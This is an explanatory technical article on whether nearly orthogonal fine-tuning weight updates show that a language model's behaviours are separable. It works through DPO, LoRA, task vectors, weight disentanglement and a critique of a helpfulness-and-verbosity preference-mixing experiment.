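# Do near-orthogonal weight updates show that a fine-tuned model's behaviours are separable?

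## Update directions, cosine similarity and what "separable" can mean

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a small, specialised dataset, after initial training on a very large body of general text. Developers use it to change how a model behaves, for example to make its answers more helpful, shorter or less toxic. It does this by changing the model's weights, which are a long list of numbers. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a list of the same length, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every weight. Fine-tuning the same model separately for helpfulness and for brevity gives two arrows, and the angle between them is easy to compute.

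The angle between the weight updates for two tasks or behaviours tends to be close to ninety degrees. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, reported this for image-classification tasks. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, reported it for helpfulness and verbosity in a small language model, and took it as evidence that the two preferences are disentangled. If they are disentangled, a developer could turn one behaviour up or down by adding or subtracting its update, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Other researchers doubt that the angle shows this. They disagree partly about experiments and partly because "separable" has at least three meanings in this literature.

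### Weights, layers and blocks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small, ordinary neural network). Each block computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the input vectors plus the outputs of all earlier blocks (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

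Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one token position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its analysis of data flow on this fact. An MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that MLP blocks also hold most of the weights. In the layout that Hu, Shen and colleagues describe in *LoRA* (2021), the attention block has four square matrices and the MLP block has two matrices, each four times as large, so the MLP block holds roughly two thirds of the total weights.

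This is why researchers often compare updates block by block. It is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the idea of a component. Each block has its own weights, but all blocks act on the same stream, so changing one block in layer 3 alters the input to every block in later layers.

### How fine-tuning moves the weights

Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower a number called the loss. A common loss for training on preferences is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without drifting too far from a fixed reference model, usually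 a copy of the language model from the start of this stage.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this second problem has an exact solution. At the solution, the reward of an answer equals a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the trained model over its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt makes that extra term cancel. One can therefore drop the reward model and train directly on triples of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with the loss

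$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m(y_w) - m(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad m(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the reference model, 𝔼 is the average over all triples, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. If training starts from the reference model, both ratios are initially 1, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference.

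The formula has no term for the direction of the weight update relative to another training run's, so any angle between the updates from a helpfulness run and a brevity run is a by-product of training.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that means 175 billion new numbers per task, and Hu and colleagues designed LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to avoid the cost. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

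$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA,$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r, the rank, is small. One square attention matrix in GPT-3 measures 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries; with r = 4, B and A together have 98,304. B starts at zero, so the update starts at zero as well. Hu and colleagues trained only attention matrices in their experiments and froze the MLP blocks. In a run of that kind the MLP update is exactly zero and has no direction to compare.

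### The update direction and its cosine

Write θ₀ for the starting weights and θ for the weights after fine-tuning, each as one long vector. The update direction is

$$\tau = \theta - \theta_0 .$$

Ilharco and colleagues gave it the name task vector, and both terms are in use. The cosine similarity of two updates is their inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

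$$\cos(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2}{\lVert \tau_1 \rVert \, \lVert \tau_2 \rVert}.$$

The value is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Suppose a model had only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| After helpfulness training | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| After brevity training | 0.9 | −1.3 | 3.2 |
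| Helpfulness update | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Brevity update | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The inner product of the updates is 0.12 − 0.12 + 0 = 0. Their lengths are 0.5 and 1.3, so their cosine is 0 / 0.65 = 0. The updates are exactly orthogonal, even though both change weights 1 and 2. Updates that change the same weights can be orthogonal if the positive and negative terms in their inner product cancel.

One can apply the same formula to part of the model, by keeping only the entries of τ that belong to, say, the MLP block of layer 12. Let weight 1 in the example be the attention block and weights 2 and 3 the MLP block. The attention cosine is then 1 (two single numbers of the same sign always give 1), and the MLP cosine is −0.12 / (0.4 × 1.237), or about −0.24. These values fit with the overall zero because the cosine for the whole model is a weighted sum of the block cosines:

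$$\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\sum_b \frac{\lVert\tau_1^{b}\rVert\,\lVert\tau_2^{b}\rVert}{\lVert\tau_1\rVert\,\lVert\tau_2\rVert}\,\cos(\tau_1^{b},\tau_2^{b}).$$

Blocks with large updates dominate the sum, and contributions from different blocks can cancel if they have opposite signs. Comparing the updates layer by layer avoids cancellation between blocks, but contributions from weights within a block can still cancel.

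The cosine between two real updates is almost never exactly zero, so people call updates near-orthogonal when it is close to zero. How close it must be depends on a baseline, which is the value the measure takes when the claimed effect is absent. For example, the baseline could be the cosine between two random vectors, or between the updates from two runs on the same task that differ only in their random seed.

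In LoRA, the factors B and A are not unique, because (BR)(R⁻¹A) is the same update as BA for any invertible matrix R. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) warns that cosines between the factors can mislead for this reason. For example, replacing B with −B and A with −A leaves the model unchanged, but the cosine between the old and new factors is −1. Comparing the products BA avoids this problem.

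### Singular directions and subspace overlap

Treating an update as one long vector throws away the fact that most weights sit in matrices, and that a matrix has a job, which is to turn input vectors into output vectors. The singular value decomposition breaks that job into elementary steps:

$$\Delta W = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

Each step measures how much of the input lies along an input direction v, multiplies that amount by a strength s, and outputs the result along an output direction u. The ordered pairs (v, u) are the singular directions of the update. In many updates, a few pairs with large s account for most of the change. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses this low-rank structure to compress and combine fine-tuned models.

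To compare two updates in these terms, take the r strongest output directions of each (or the r strongest input directions), put them as columns into matrices U₁ and U₂, and compute the subspace overlap

$$\phi = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_1^\top U_2 \rVert_F^2 .$$

This amounts to squaring the cosine between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, adding the squares, and dividing by r. The result ranges from 0, when the two sets span perpendicular spaces, to 1, when they span the same space. A floor and a wall that meet at a right angle share one of their two directions, so their overlap is ½. *MiLoRA* (2024) uses this measure to compare an update with the original weight matrix, and Hu and colleagues used a close variant to compare LoRA runs of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same model. The two runs' strongest directions overlapped by more than 0.5, while their weaker ones had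 little in common.

*QuanTA* (2024) offers an explanation for that pattern. When a task needs only a low-rank change, the update's strongest directions contain that change, and the rest are random drift from training, which is nearly perpendicular from one run to the next. The pattern depends on the task. Updates for RTE, a dataset of simple inference questions, showed it, but updates for DROP, a harder reading-comprehension dataset, shared directions much further down the ranking by strength.

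Two weight updates can have a cosine similarity of 0 even when their output subspaces overlap completely. For example, the rank-one updates u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ, with v₁ perpendicular to v₂, have a cosine of 0 when flattened into vectors. Their input directions also have an overlap of 0, but their output directions have an overlap of 1, because both updates push the residual stream along u and differ only in which inputs activate them. Whether these updates count as separate therefore depends on whether one compares their input or output directions.

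### The linear approximation

So far nothing has connected the weights to behaviour. The outputs f(x; θ) of a network on an input x (for a language model, the scores from which it computes the probability of the next token) depend on the weights in a complicated, curved way. Close to the starting point one can replace the curve by its tangent:

$$f(x; \theta_0 + \tau) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau .$$

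The Jacobian, J(x), is a table with a row for every output and a column for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that weight changes, at θ₀ and for the input x. In the approximation, the effects of two updates add up, so their combined effect is J(x)τ₁ + J(x)τ₂.

The linear approximation is accurate when the weight changes are small enough. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within that range for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image-classification tasks and then inserted the resulting updates into the linear formula. The approximation was poor for these models. Its accuracy on single tasks fell well below that of the real fine-tuned models at every model size. With the sum of all eight updates, the smallest model's average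 accuracy was 71.4% in the real network and 57.1% in the linear approximation.

To get round this, the same researchers proposed tangent-space fine-tuning, which freezes the starting weights and trains the linear approximation itself by adjusting τ. Erdogan combined that method with DPO. Linearity then holds by construction, which guarantees that the effects of two updates add up, but the brevity update could still have an effect where one wanted only helpfulness.

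### Weight disentanglement

That further property has a name. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider several tasks, each with its own set of inputs D_t, and assume that these sets do not overlap. A model is weight-disentangled with respect to the updates τ₁, …, τ_T if, for every choice of scaling factors α within some range,

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_{i}\alpha_i\tau_i\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks.}\end{cases}$$

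On a picture of a car, the model with all updates added should behave exactly like the model with only the car update. On a picture unrelated to any of the tasks, it should behave like the original model. Interference is any departure from this behaviour.

In practice, disentanglement comes in degrees. For two classification tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure disentanglement error by comparing the combined model with the model that has only one task's update. They count how often the two models' predictions differ on that task's inputs, then add the rates for both tasks. In CLIP, the error was small near the starting weights and grew once the updates' scaling factors went above 1. As they note, disentanglement does not measure quality, since an update that had no effect would be perfectly disentangled from all others.

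The linear approximation turns the definition into a short condition. Take an input x from task t and add the updates of tasks t and j:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau_t+\tau_j)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J(x)\tau_t+J(x)\tau_j .$$

Disentanglement requires this to equal what τ_t produces alone, f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ_t. The last term therefore has to vanish:

$$J(x)\,\tau_j = 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in D_t .$$

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. The lemma involves the update of task j and the slopes on the inputs of task t, but not the update of task t. The cosine, by contrast, involves both updates and no inputs.

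The three-weight model shows that orthogonality does not logically imply a lack of interference, or follow from it. Suppose the slopes on a helpfulness prompt are J(x) = (1, 1, 0). The helpfulness update moves the output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the brevity update moves it by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so there is interference even though the cosine is exactly 0. On another prompt, with J(x) = (3, 4, 0), the brevity update moves the output by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so there is no interference. Conversely, an update of (0, 0.4, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with the helpfulness update but does not change the output on any prompt where J(x) = (1, 0, 0).

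The definition also fits preferences less well than image tasks. Cars and handwritten digits appear in different images, but the answer to nearly any prompt can vary in both helpfulness and length. If every prompt belongs to both tasks, the assumption of non-overlapping inputs fails, and the strict condition would require the brevity update to leave all outputs unchanged, which would defeat its purpose. It makes more sense here to require only that adding the brevity update changes the length of answers and leaves a chosen measure of their helpfulness unchanged. The original definition did not need such a measure.

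### Three claims under one word

When someone writes that two behaviours are separable in a model's weights, they may be making any of these claims:

- *Near-orthogonality*: the updates point in different directions. This is a statement about two lists of numbers, and a cosine settles it, given a baseline.
- *Weight disentanglement*: one can add the updates without interference. This is a statement about outputs, and testing it means running the combined model.
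- *Functional modularity*: each behaviour depends on a component of its own, which one can change or remove so that this behaviour changes and the others do not. Testing it means intervening on the component and measuring several behaviours afterwards.

Published work uses these senses of "separable" fairly interchangeably. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes weight-space directions that affect only their own task's inputs, which is disentanglement, but calls the arrangement a modular structure. Erdogan calls the preference updates modular partly because of their cosine similarities. Liu and colleagues are more careful and treat orthogonality as a consequence of functional separation, not its cause.

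Disentanglement does not guarantee modularity either. Two tasks could rely on the same MLP block but have updates to it that don't interfere, because each takes effect only on its own task's inputs. Both updates could be added without harm, but deleting the block would ruin both tasks. Whether a model is modular also depends on what counts as a component. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting update from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure. This is some evidence of modularity if a direction in weight space can count as a component, although perplexity measures only a small part of what else the model does. The experiment is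 not evidence either way if a component has to be a block or a set of neurons, since the update may change every layer.

If a model were strictly modular, each behaviour would have its own weights and fine-tuning for a behaviour would change only those. The updates for two behaviours would then have no non-zero entries in common, and their cosine would be exactly zero. Nobody in the dispute denies this, and few deny that the measured cosines are small. They disagree about whether near-orthogonal updates are good evidence for disentanglement or modularity, or whether small cosines would be just as likely in a model with neither.

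## The helpfulness and verbosity experiment

Erdogan's February 2026 paper is the main source for the claim that a model can hold two preferences in separate updates. Erdogan's practical complaint about DPO is that a developer who cares about both helpfulness and length has to merge the two kinds of preference into one training signal. The trained model then has a fixed balance between them, and changing it means training again. With a separate update for each preference, the developer could choose the balance after training.

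### Training and mixing the updates

Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on 6,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and, separately, on 6,000 for verbosity. The data come from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, two public collections of rated answers. Erdogan ran both trainings with ordinary DPO and again with tangent-space DPO (TS-DPO), which gives one pair of weight updates for each method.

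TS-DPO applies the DPO loss to the linear approximation f_lin(x; τ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ instead of the real network. For each preference pair, it uses this approximation to compute the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, calculates the loss from them, and adjusts τ with a gradient step.

The Jacobian J(x) is too large to store. The model has about 1.24 billion weights and 128,256 possible next tokens, so J(x) would have nearly 160 trillion entries for a single token position. A Jacobian-vector product gives J(x)τ without storing J(x), by computing the rate at which the scores change when the weights move along τ. Every pass through the model needs one of these products, so TS-DPO trains more slowly than ordinary DPO.

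Erdogan then mixed the two updates with weights λ₁ and λ₂:

$$\tau_{\text{mix}} = \lambda_1 \tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2 \tau_{\text{verb}} .$$

With ordinary DPO, the mixture goes into the weights of the real network, while with TS-DPO it goes into the linear formula and the starting weights stay unchanged. One sweep keeps λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, so more of one preference means less of the other. Another fixes λ₁ at 1 and raises λ₂ from 0 to 1, and a third continues up to λ₂ = 5.

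Erdogan scored every mixture on accuracy and reward. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the reward scores, a separate reward model built on Mistral-7B rates answers the model writes itself for helpfulness and verbosity. Erdogan marks lower verbosity scores as better, so the goal is presumably concise answers.

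### Cosines, norms and activations

The geometric analysis compares the updates layer by layer, with the attention and MLP blocks apart. These blocks differ greatly in size. The model has 16 layers, a residual stream of width d = 2,048 and an MLP block of inner width d_ff = 8,192, dimensions that *Keyless Attention* (2026) also lists. Its 32 query heads (the parts of the attention block that determine what each token looks for) share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices have only d_kv = 512 columns each. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) gives the counting rule for layers of this type:

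$$P_{\text{attn}} \approx 2d^2 + 2d\,d_{kv} \approx 10.5 \text{ million}, \qquad P_{\text{mlp}} \approx 3d\,d_{\text{ff}} \approx 50.3 \text{ million}.$$

The MLP blocks therefore hold about 83% of the weights in each layer, more than the two thirds in the older layout that Hu and colleagues described. Across all 16 layers, there are 168 million attention weights and 805 million MLP weights. Nearly all the rest, about 263 million, are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. A comparison of attention and MLP blocks leaves out this table because it belongs to neither.

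This gives 32 cosines between the helpfulness and verbosity updates for each method, one per block. They are near zero in most blocks with both methods, and lower with TS-DPO. Erdogan concludes that TS-DPO preserves "more disentangled preference directions" and does not blend the objectives.

Erdogan also measured the length (the norm) of the helpfulness update in every block. With both methods, updates are longer in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, and Erdogan infers that the model adapts to preferences mainly in its MLP blocks. But MLP blocks have more weights, so their updates would be about 2.2 times as long (the square root of 50.3/10.5) even if every weight in both kinds of block moved by the same amount. TS-DPO produces longer updates overall and concentrates them in the deeper layers, while ordinary DPO spreads them more evenly.

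A third analysis compares activations. Erdogan fed the same prompts to the original model, the helpfulness model and the verbosity model, and recorded the hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at the last token. Subtracting the original model's hidden state from each of the other two gives the change that each update causes on a prompt x, written Δh_help(x) and Δh_verb(x). For TS-DPO, these changes come from the linear approximation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds a direction a for the helpfulness changes and a direction b for the verbosity changes that maximise the correlation between a·Δh_help(x) and b·Δh_verb(x) across prompts. It repeats this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, which gives a declining list of correlations. The list declines faster with TS-DPO, and Erdogan takes this as a sign of a sharper functional separation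 between the preferences.

The CCA comparison is closer to behaviour than a cosine between weights, because it uses actual prompts. But a canonical correlation measures whether two changes have similar sizes on the same prompts and ignores their directions. Suppose both updates act strongly on long prompts and weakly on short ones, the helpfulness update along a direction u and the verbosity update along a perpendicular direction v. Their canonical correlation is then 1, even though the changes are perpendicular. Conversely, if an update moves the hidden states along only a few directions, there can be only a few correlations, whatever the other update does. Erdogan describes the fast decline partly as variance confined to a smaller subspace. The CCA result is therefore compatible with separate functions but is fairly weak evidence for them.

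### How the mixtures performed

An appendix to the paper lists the scores for every mixture, and these bear on the question more directly than the geometry does. The most informative accuracies are these:

| Mixture (λ₁, λ₂) | Ordinary DPO, helpfulness | Ordinary DPO, verbosity | TS-DPO, helpfulness | TS-DPO, verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.799 | 0.279 | 0.785 | 0.305 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.783 | 0.294 | 0.790 | 0.305 |
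| (1, 0.2) | 0.666 | 0.331 | 0.790 | 0.313 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.446 | 0.405 | 0.791 | 0.319 |
| (1, 1) | 0.423 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.365 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.772 | 0.295 | 0.766 | 0.333 |
| (0, 1) | 0.710 | 0.391 | 0.693 | 0.396 |

With TS-DPO, adding the whole verbosity update to the whole helpfulness update raises verbosity accuracy by six points and leaves helpfulness accuracy unchanged at about 0.79. This is the best evidence for separability in the paper. The separation is incomplete, because adding the helpfulness update to the verbosity update lowers verbosity accuracy by three points (0.396 to 0.365), but this loss is small compared with the ten-point gain in helpfulness.

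With ordinary DPO, adding only 0.3 of the verbosity update cuts helpfulness accuracy from 0.799 to 0.446, which is worse than guessing. The full sum of the two updates does worse on helpfulness than either update alone. Even adding the helpfulness update lowers helpfulness accuracy, from 0.710 to 0.423, when the model already has the verbosity update. When the same mixture appears in two sweeps, its accuracies differ by at most two points, so measurement noise cannot explain a drop this large.

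Both pairs of updates are near-orthogonal in most layers, but only one pair combined well, so near-orthogonality did not predict which pair would.

A defender of the geometric reading could reply that the cosines were lower with TS-DPO, and that TS-DPO is also the method whose updates combined better. Perhaps what matters is how close to zero the cosine is. Two pairs of updates are too few to rule this out. But there is a comparison within ordinary DPO that this reply cannot handle. The mixtures (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) use the same two updates in the same proportion, and differ only in scale. Scaling does not change a cosine:

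$$\cos(0.5\,\tau_{\text{help}},\; 0.5\,\tau_{\text{verb}}) = \cos(\tau_{\text{help}},\; \tau_{\text{verb}}).$$

Helpfulness accuracy is 0.772 at half strength and 0.423 at full strength. The angle between the updates is the same at both strengths in every layer and block, so it cannot explain the difference.

The more likely explanation is curvature. The verbosity update leaves helpfulness accuracy at 0.710 when applied to the starting model, but less than a third of it ruins that accuracy when applied to the model that already has the helpfulness update. The effect of a step along τ_verb therefore seems to depend heavily on where in weight space the step begins, as one would expect if the network's slopes change along the way. In CLIP, disentanglement error grows with the scaling factors, which also fits this explanation.

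TS-DPO rules out this kind of failure by construction, since its slopes are fixed at θ₀. The scores of the (0.5, 0.5) mixture are exactly the average of the scores of the two single-preference models:

$$f(x;\theta_0) + \tfrac12 J(x)\tau_{\text{help}} + \tfrac12 J(x)\tau_{\text{verb}} = \tfrac12 f_{\text{lin}}(x;\tau_{\text{help}}) + \tfrac12 f_{\text{lin}}(x;\tau_{\text{verb}}).$$

This holds for any two updates, including two that point in nearly the same direction. The smooth interpolation between preferences is a success for a developer, as Erdogan says, but it does not show that the angle between the updates contributed to it. Erdogan also reports that TS-DPO gives a broader range of trade-offs than standard DPO in most settings, but this does not show that the angle contributed either.

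We can infer less from the equation about the sum at full strength, where the verbosity update could still have changed how the model ranks helpfulness pairs. It had little effect, which is a real finding about these two updates. But Erdogan trained only one pair, so we can't tell whether the finding is connected to the angle between the updates. Testing this would require training several pairs of tangent-space updates with different cosines and measuring how well each pair combines.

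### Where the accuracies and reward scores disagree

As λ₂ goes from 0 to 1 with ordinary DPO, helpfulness accuracy collapses, but the helpfulness reward stays between 50.3 and 51.7. Judged only by the answers the model writes, the ordinary updates combine well in this range. At λ₂ = 2, the helpfulness reward falls to 39.2 with ordinary DPO but is 55.8 with TS-DPO, and at λ₂ = 5 the figures are 33.1 and 44.7. On both measures, the TS-DPO updates seem to tolerate more mixing, but ordinary DPO breaks down at a lower λ₂ on accuracy than on reward.

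Such a disagreement has a precedent. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of accuracy, which they call ranking accuracy, with the win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. The two measures moved together early in training, while the model was still close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it had moved too far away. A mixture at full strength lies further from the starting weights than one at half strength, so accuracy and answer quality may well diverge at full strength.

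Something also seems to be wrong with the reward scores themselves. The mixture (1, 0) is the helpfulness model in all three sweeps, yet with ordinary DPO its helpfulness reward is 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3, while its accuracy is practically the same each time. The (1, 1) mixture of TS-DPO scores 51.7 in one sweep and 56.6 in another. With ordinary DPO, the mixtures (0, 1) and (1, 1) have identical reward scores to two decimal places, 51.11 for helpfulness and 49.14 for verbosity, even though their helpfulness accuracies are 0.710 and 0.423. These discrepancies could come from a copying error or an undocumented difference in how Erdogan ran the sweeps. Either way, gaps of a few points between reward scores in this table mean little, including most of the gaps between the two methods at moderate mixtures.

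### Whether the model learned the verbosity preference

Every verbosity accuracy that Erdogan lists is below 0.5. The highest, 0.475, comes from an ordinary DPO mixture in which helpfulness accuracy has already collapsed. After training on verbosity alone, both methods rank only about 39% of the verbosity pairs correctly. If the model barely learned this preference, the experiment compares the direction of helpfulness with the direction of something unknown, and a cosine near zero would be unsurprising.

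However, low accuracy does not prove that training failed. The DPO loss depends on how far the model has moved relative to its reference, so it can fall a long way while the ranking stays wrong. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one, and training halves the gap to 5. With β = 0.1, the difference inside the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

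Chen and colleagues found that this is normal. Widely used preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking, and the reference model's likelihoods largely determined the final accuracy. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) still lists this difficulty as a known limitation of the method. Length also has an effect, because the answers in a verbosity pair differ in length and a longer answer tends to have a lower probability, which is a product over its tokens.

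Erdogan does not list the accuracy of the original model, the mixture (0, 0), which would clear up much of this. If the original model ranked 20% of the verbosity pairs correctly, the verbosity model's 39% would be substantial progress, but if it already ranked 39% correctly, verbosity training did nothing that this measure can detect. The verbosity model ranks more verbosity pairs correctly than the helpfulness model (0.391 against 0.279 with ordinary DPO), but this could also happen if verbosity training had no effect and helpfulness training made the rankings worse.

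The reward scores do not help show that the two behaviours are separable. With TS-DPO, the verbosity score is 59.8 after training on verbosity alone and about 55 after training on helpfulness alone. Erdogan marks lower scores as better, so the model trained on verbosity seems to do worse on verbosity than the one trained on helpfulness.

### Learning rates, baselines and scale

Erdogan chose the learning rates, which set the size of each training step, separately for each method. For helpfulness, the rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ with ordinary DPO and 1 × 10⁻⁵ with TS-DPO. For verbosity, it was 1 × 10⁻⁵ with ordinary DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ with TS-DPO. This is reasonable if the aim is to get the best results from each method, but it means that the two pairs of updates differ in more than linearity, and that λ₂ = 0.3 may not represent the same amount of verbosity training in both.

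The learning rate may matter a lot. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also used ordinary DPO to train separate updates for helpfulness and harmlessness, on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fiftieth of the rate Erdogan used for helpfulness. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding both updates at full strength raised the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.37 and the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 1.97. The preferences and model differ from Erdogan's, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but this result shows that ordinary DPO updates can combine without a collapse. Liang and colleagues warn that preferences may interfere when a developer combines more of them.

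Erdogan gives no baseline for the cosines, either from random vectors or from a second run on the same preference with another seed. Liang and colleagues do report a same-preference baseline for ordinary DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, with a cosine of about 0.998 across three seeds. Erdogan also doesn't report how much the mixing results vary between training runs. The repeated rows in the table come from evaluating the same updates again, so they can't show whether a new helpfulness run and a new verbosity run would collapse at the same point.

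The reward scores are based on greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Erdogan notes that this may bias the results towards shorter answers, which matters in a study of verbosity. TS-DPO also failed to reach some of the possible trade-offs, including those with the best verbosity. Erdogan could not compare it with directional preference alignment, the most closely related method, because that method's full training code is not public. The paper covers one small model and two preferences, and Erdogan asks for tests on more datasets, larger models and more preferences before anyone makes definitive claims about how well the method scales or whether it is superior.

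## The view that near-orthogonal updates reflect separate functions

Erdogan tested one pair of preferences, but the idea behind the geometric analysis is older and comes mostly from image classification. A strictly modular network would have orthogonal updates for different tasks. Supporters of this view find updates that are nearly orthogonal and combine well, and reason backwards to infer that the network handles the tasks separately.

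### Why the angles looked informative

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image datasets, including cars, textures, handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Most pairs of weight updates were close to orthogonal. The researchers also added the updates for every pair of tasks and measured normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Normalised accuracy averaged 98.9% over all pairs, and the best model merged from all eight updates reached 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that the updates interfere so little with each other because they are nearly orthogonal.

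The exceptions to near-orthogonality are probably the best evidence that the angles reflect how the tasks are related. The highest cosines were between MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, which all require a model to read digits, and between EuroSAT and RESISC45, which both consist of satellite images. If the angles depended only on the huge number of weights, they would not track what the tasks have in common. This pattern suggests that updates with a raised cosine share something, but it is weaker evidence about low cosines. A cosine near zero, such as the one between cars and textures, could mean that the tasks share nothing or that the cosine doesn't pick up what they share.

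Ilharco and colleagues also showed that update directions are selective. In ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP versions they used, subtracting a task's update cut accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general object-recognition dataset, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in every layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. The task's update did no more damage to ImageNet accuracy than a random change of the same size, while the loss on the target task depended on the update's direction. They subtracted only one update at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether the angle between two updates matters.

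An experiment with analogies suggests that a single update can have separable ingredients. To build a classifier of sentiment in Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues computed

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + \big(\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}\big),$$

where the two "text" updates come from training on unlabelled reviews. In the smallest version of T5, a text model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, about half of the way to the 91.1% that training on labelled Yelp reviews achieves. In the largest version they tried, it gained only 0.1 points.

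### Disentanglement as a product of pre-training

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the explanation in the network's outputs. Their condition, weight disentanglement, holds exactly when the merged model can be written as a sum of functions, one for each task, that are each zero outside their own task's inputs. The definition does not involve the angle between updates. They introduced the idea that pre-trained networks separate tasks in weight space, but their evidence is mostly about the networks' behaviour.

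Tangent-space fine-tuning strengthened this property. On ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP version, it raised average accuracy after adding all eight task updates from 71.4% to 76.5%, and normalised accuracy from 76.5% to 85.4%. It also made forgetting more precise. With ImageNet accuracy held to at least 95% of its original value, accuracy on the target task fell to 10.9% after subtracting a tangent-space update, compared with 24.0% after subtracting an ordinary one. When updates were added, the advantage of tangent-space fine-tuning shrank with model size, from 5.1 points on ViT-B/32 to 3.4 on ViT-L/14.

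The researchers then repeated the addition experiment with networks that had no pre-training. A randomly initialised ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% when fine-tuned on each task alone, but the sum of the eight updates scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Tangent-space training did no better, with 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% for the sum. Linearity therefore isn't enough to make updates combine, and pre-training must contribute something. These networks could also be used to test the geometric view. If their updates turned out to be nearly orthogonal too, that would show that near-orthogonal updates can completely fail to combine.

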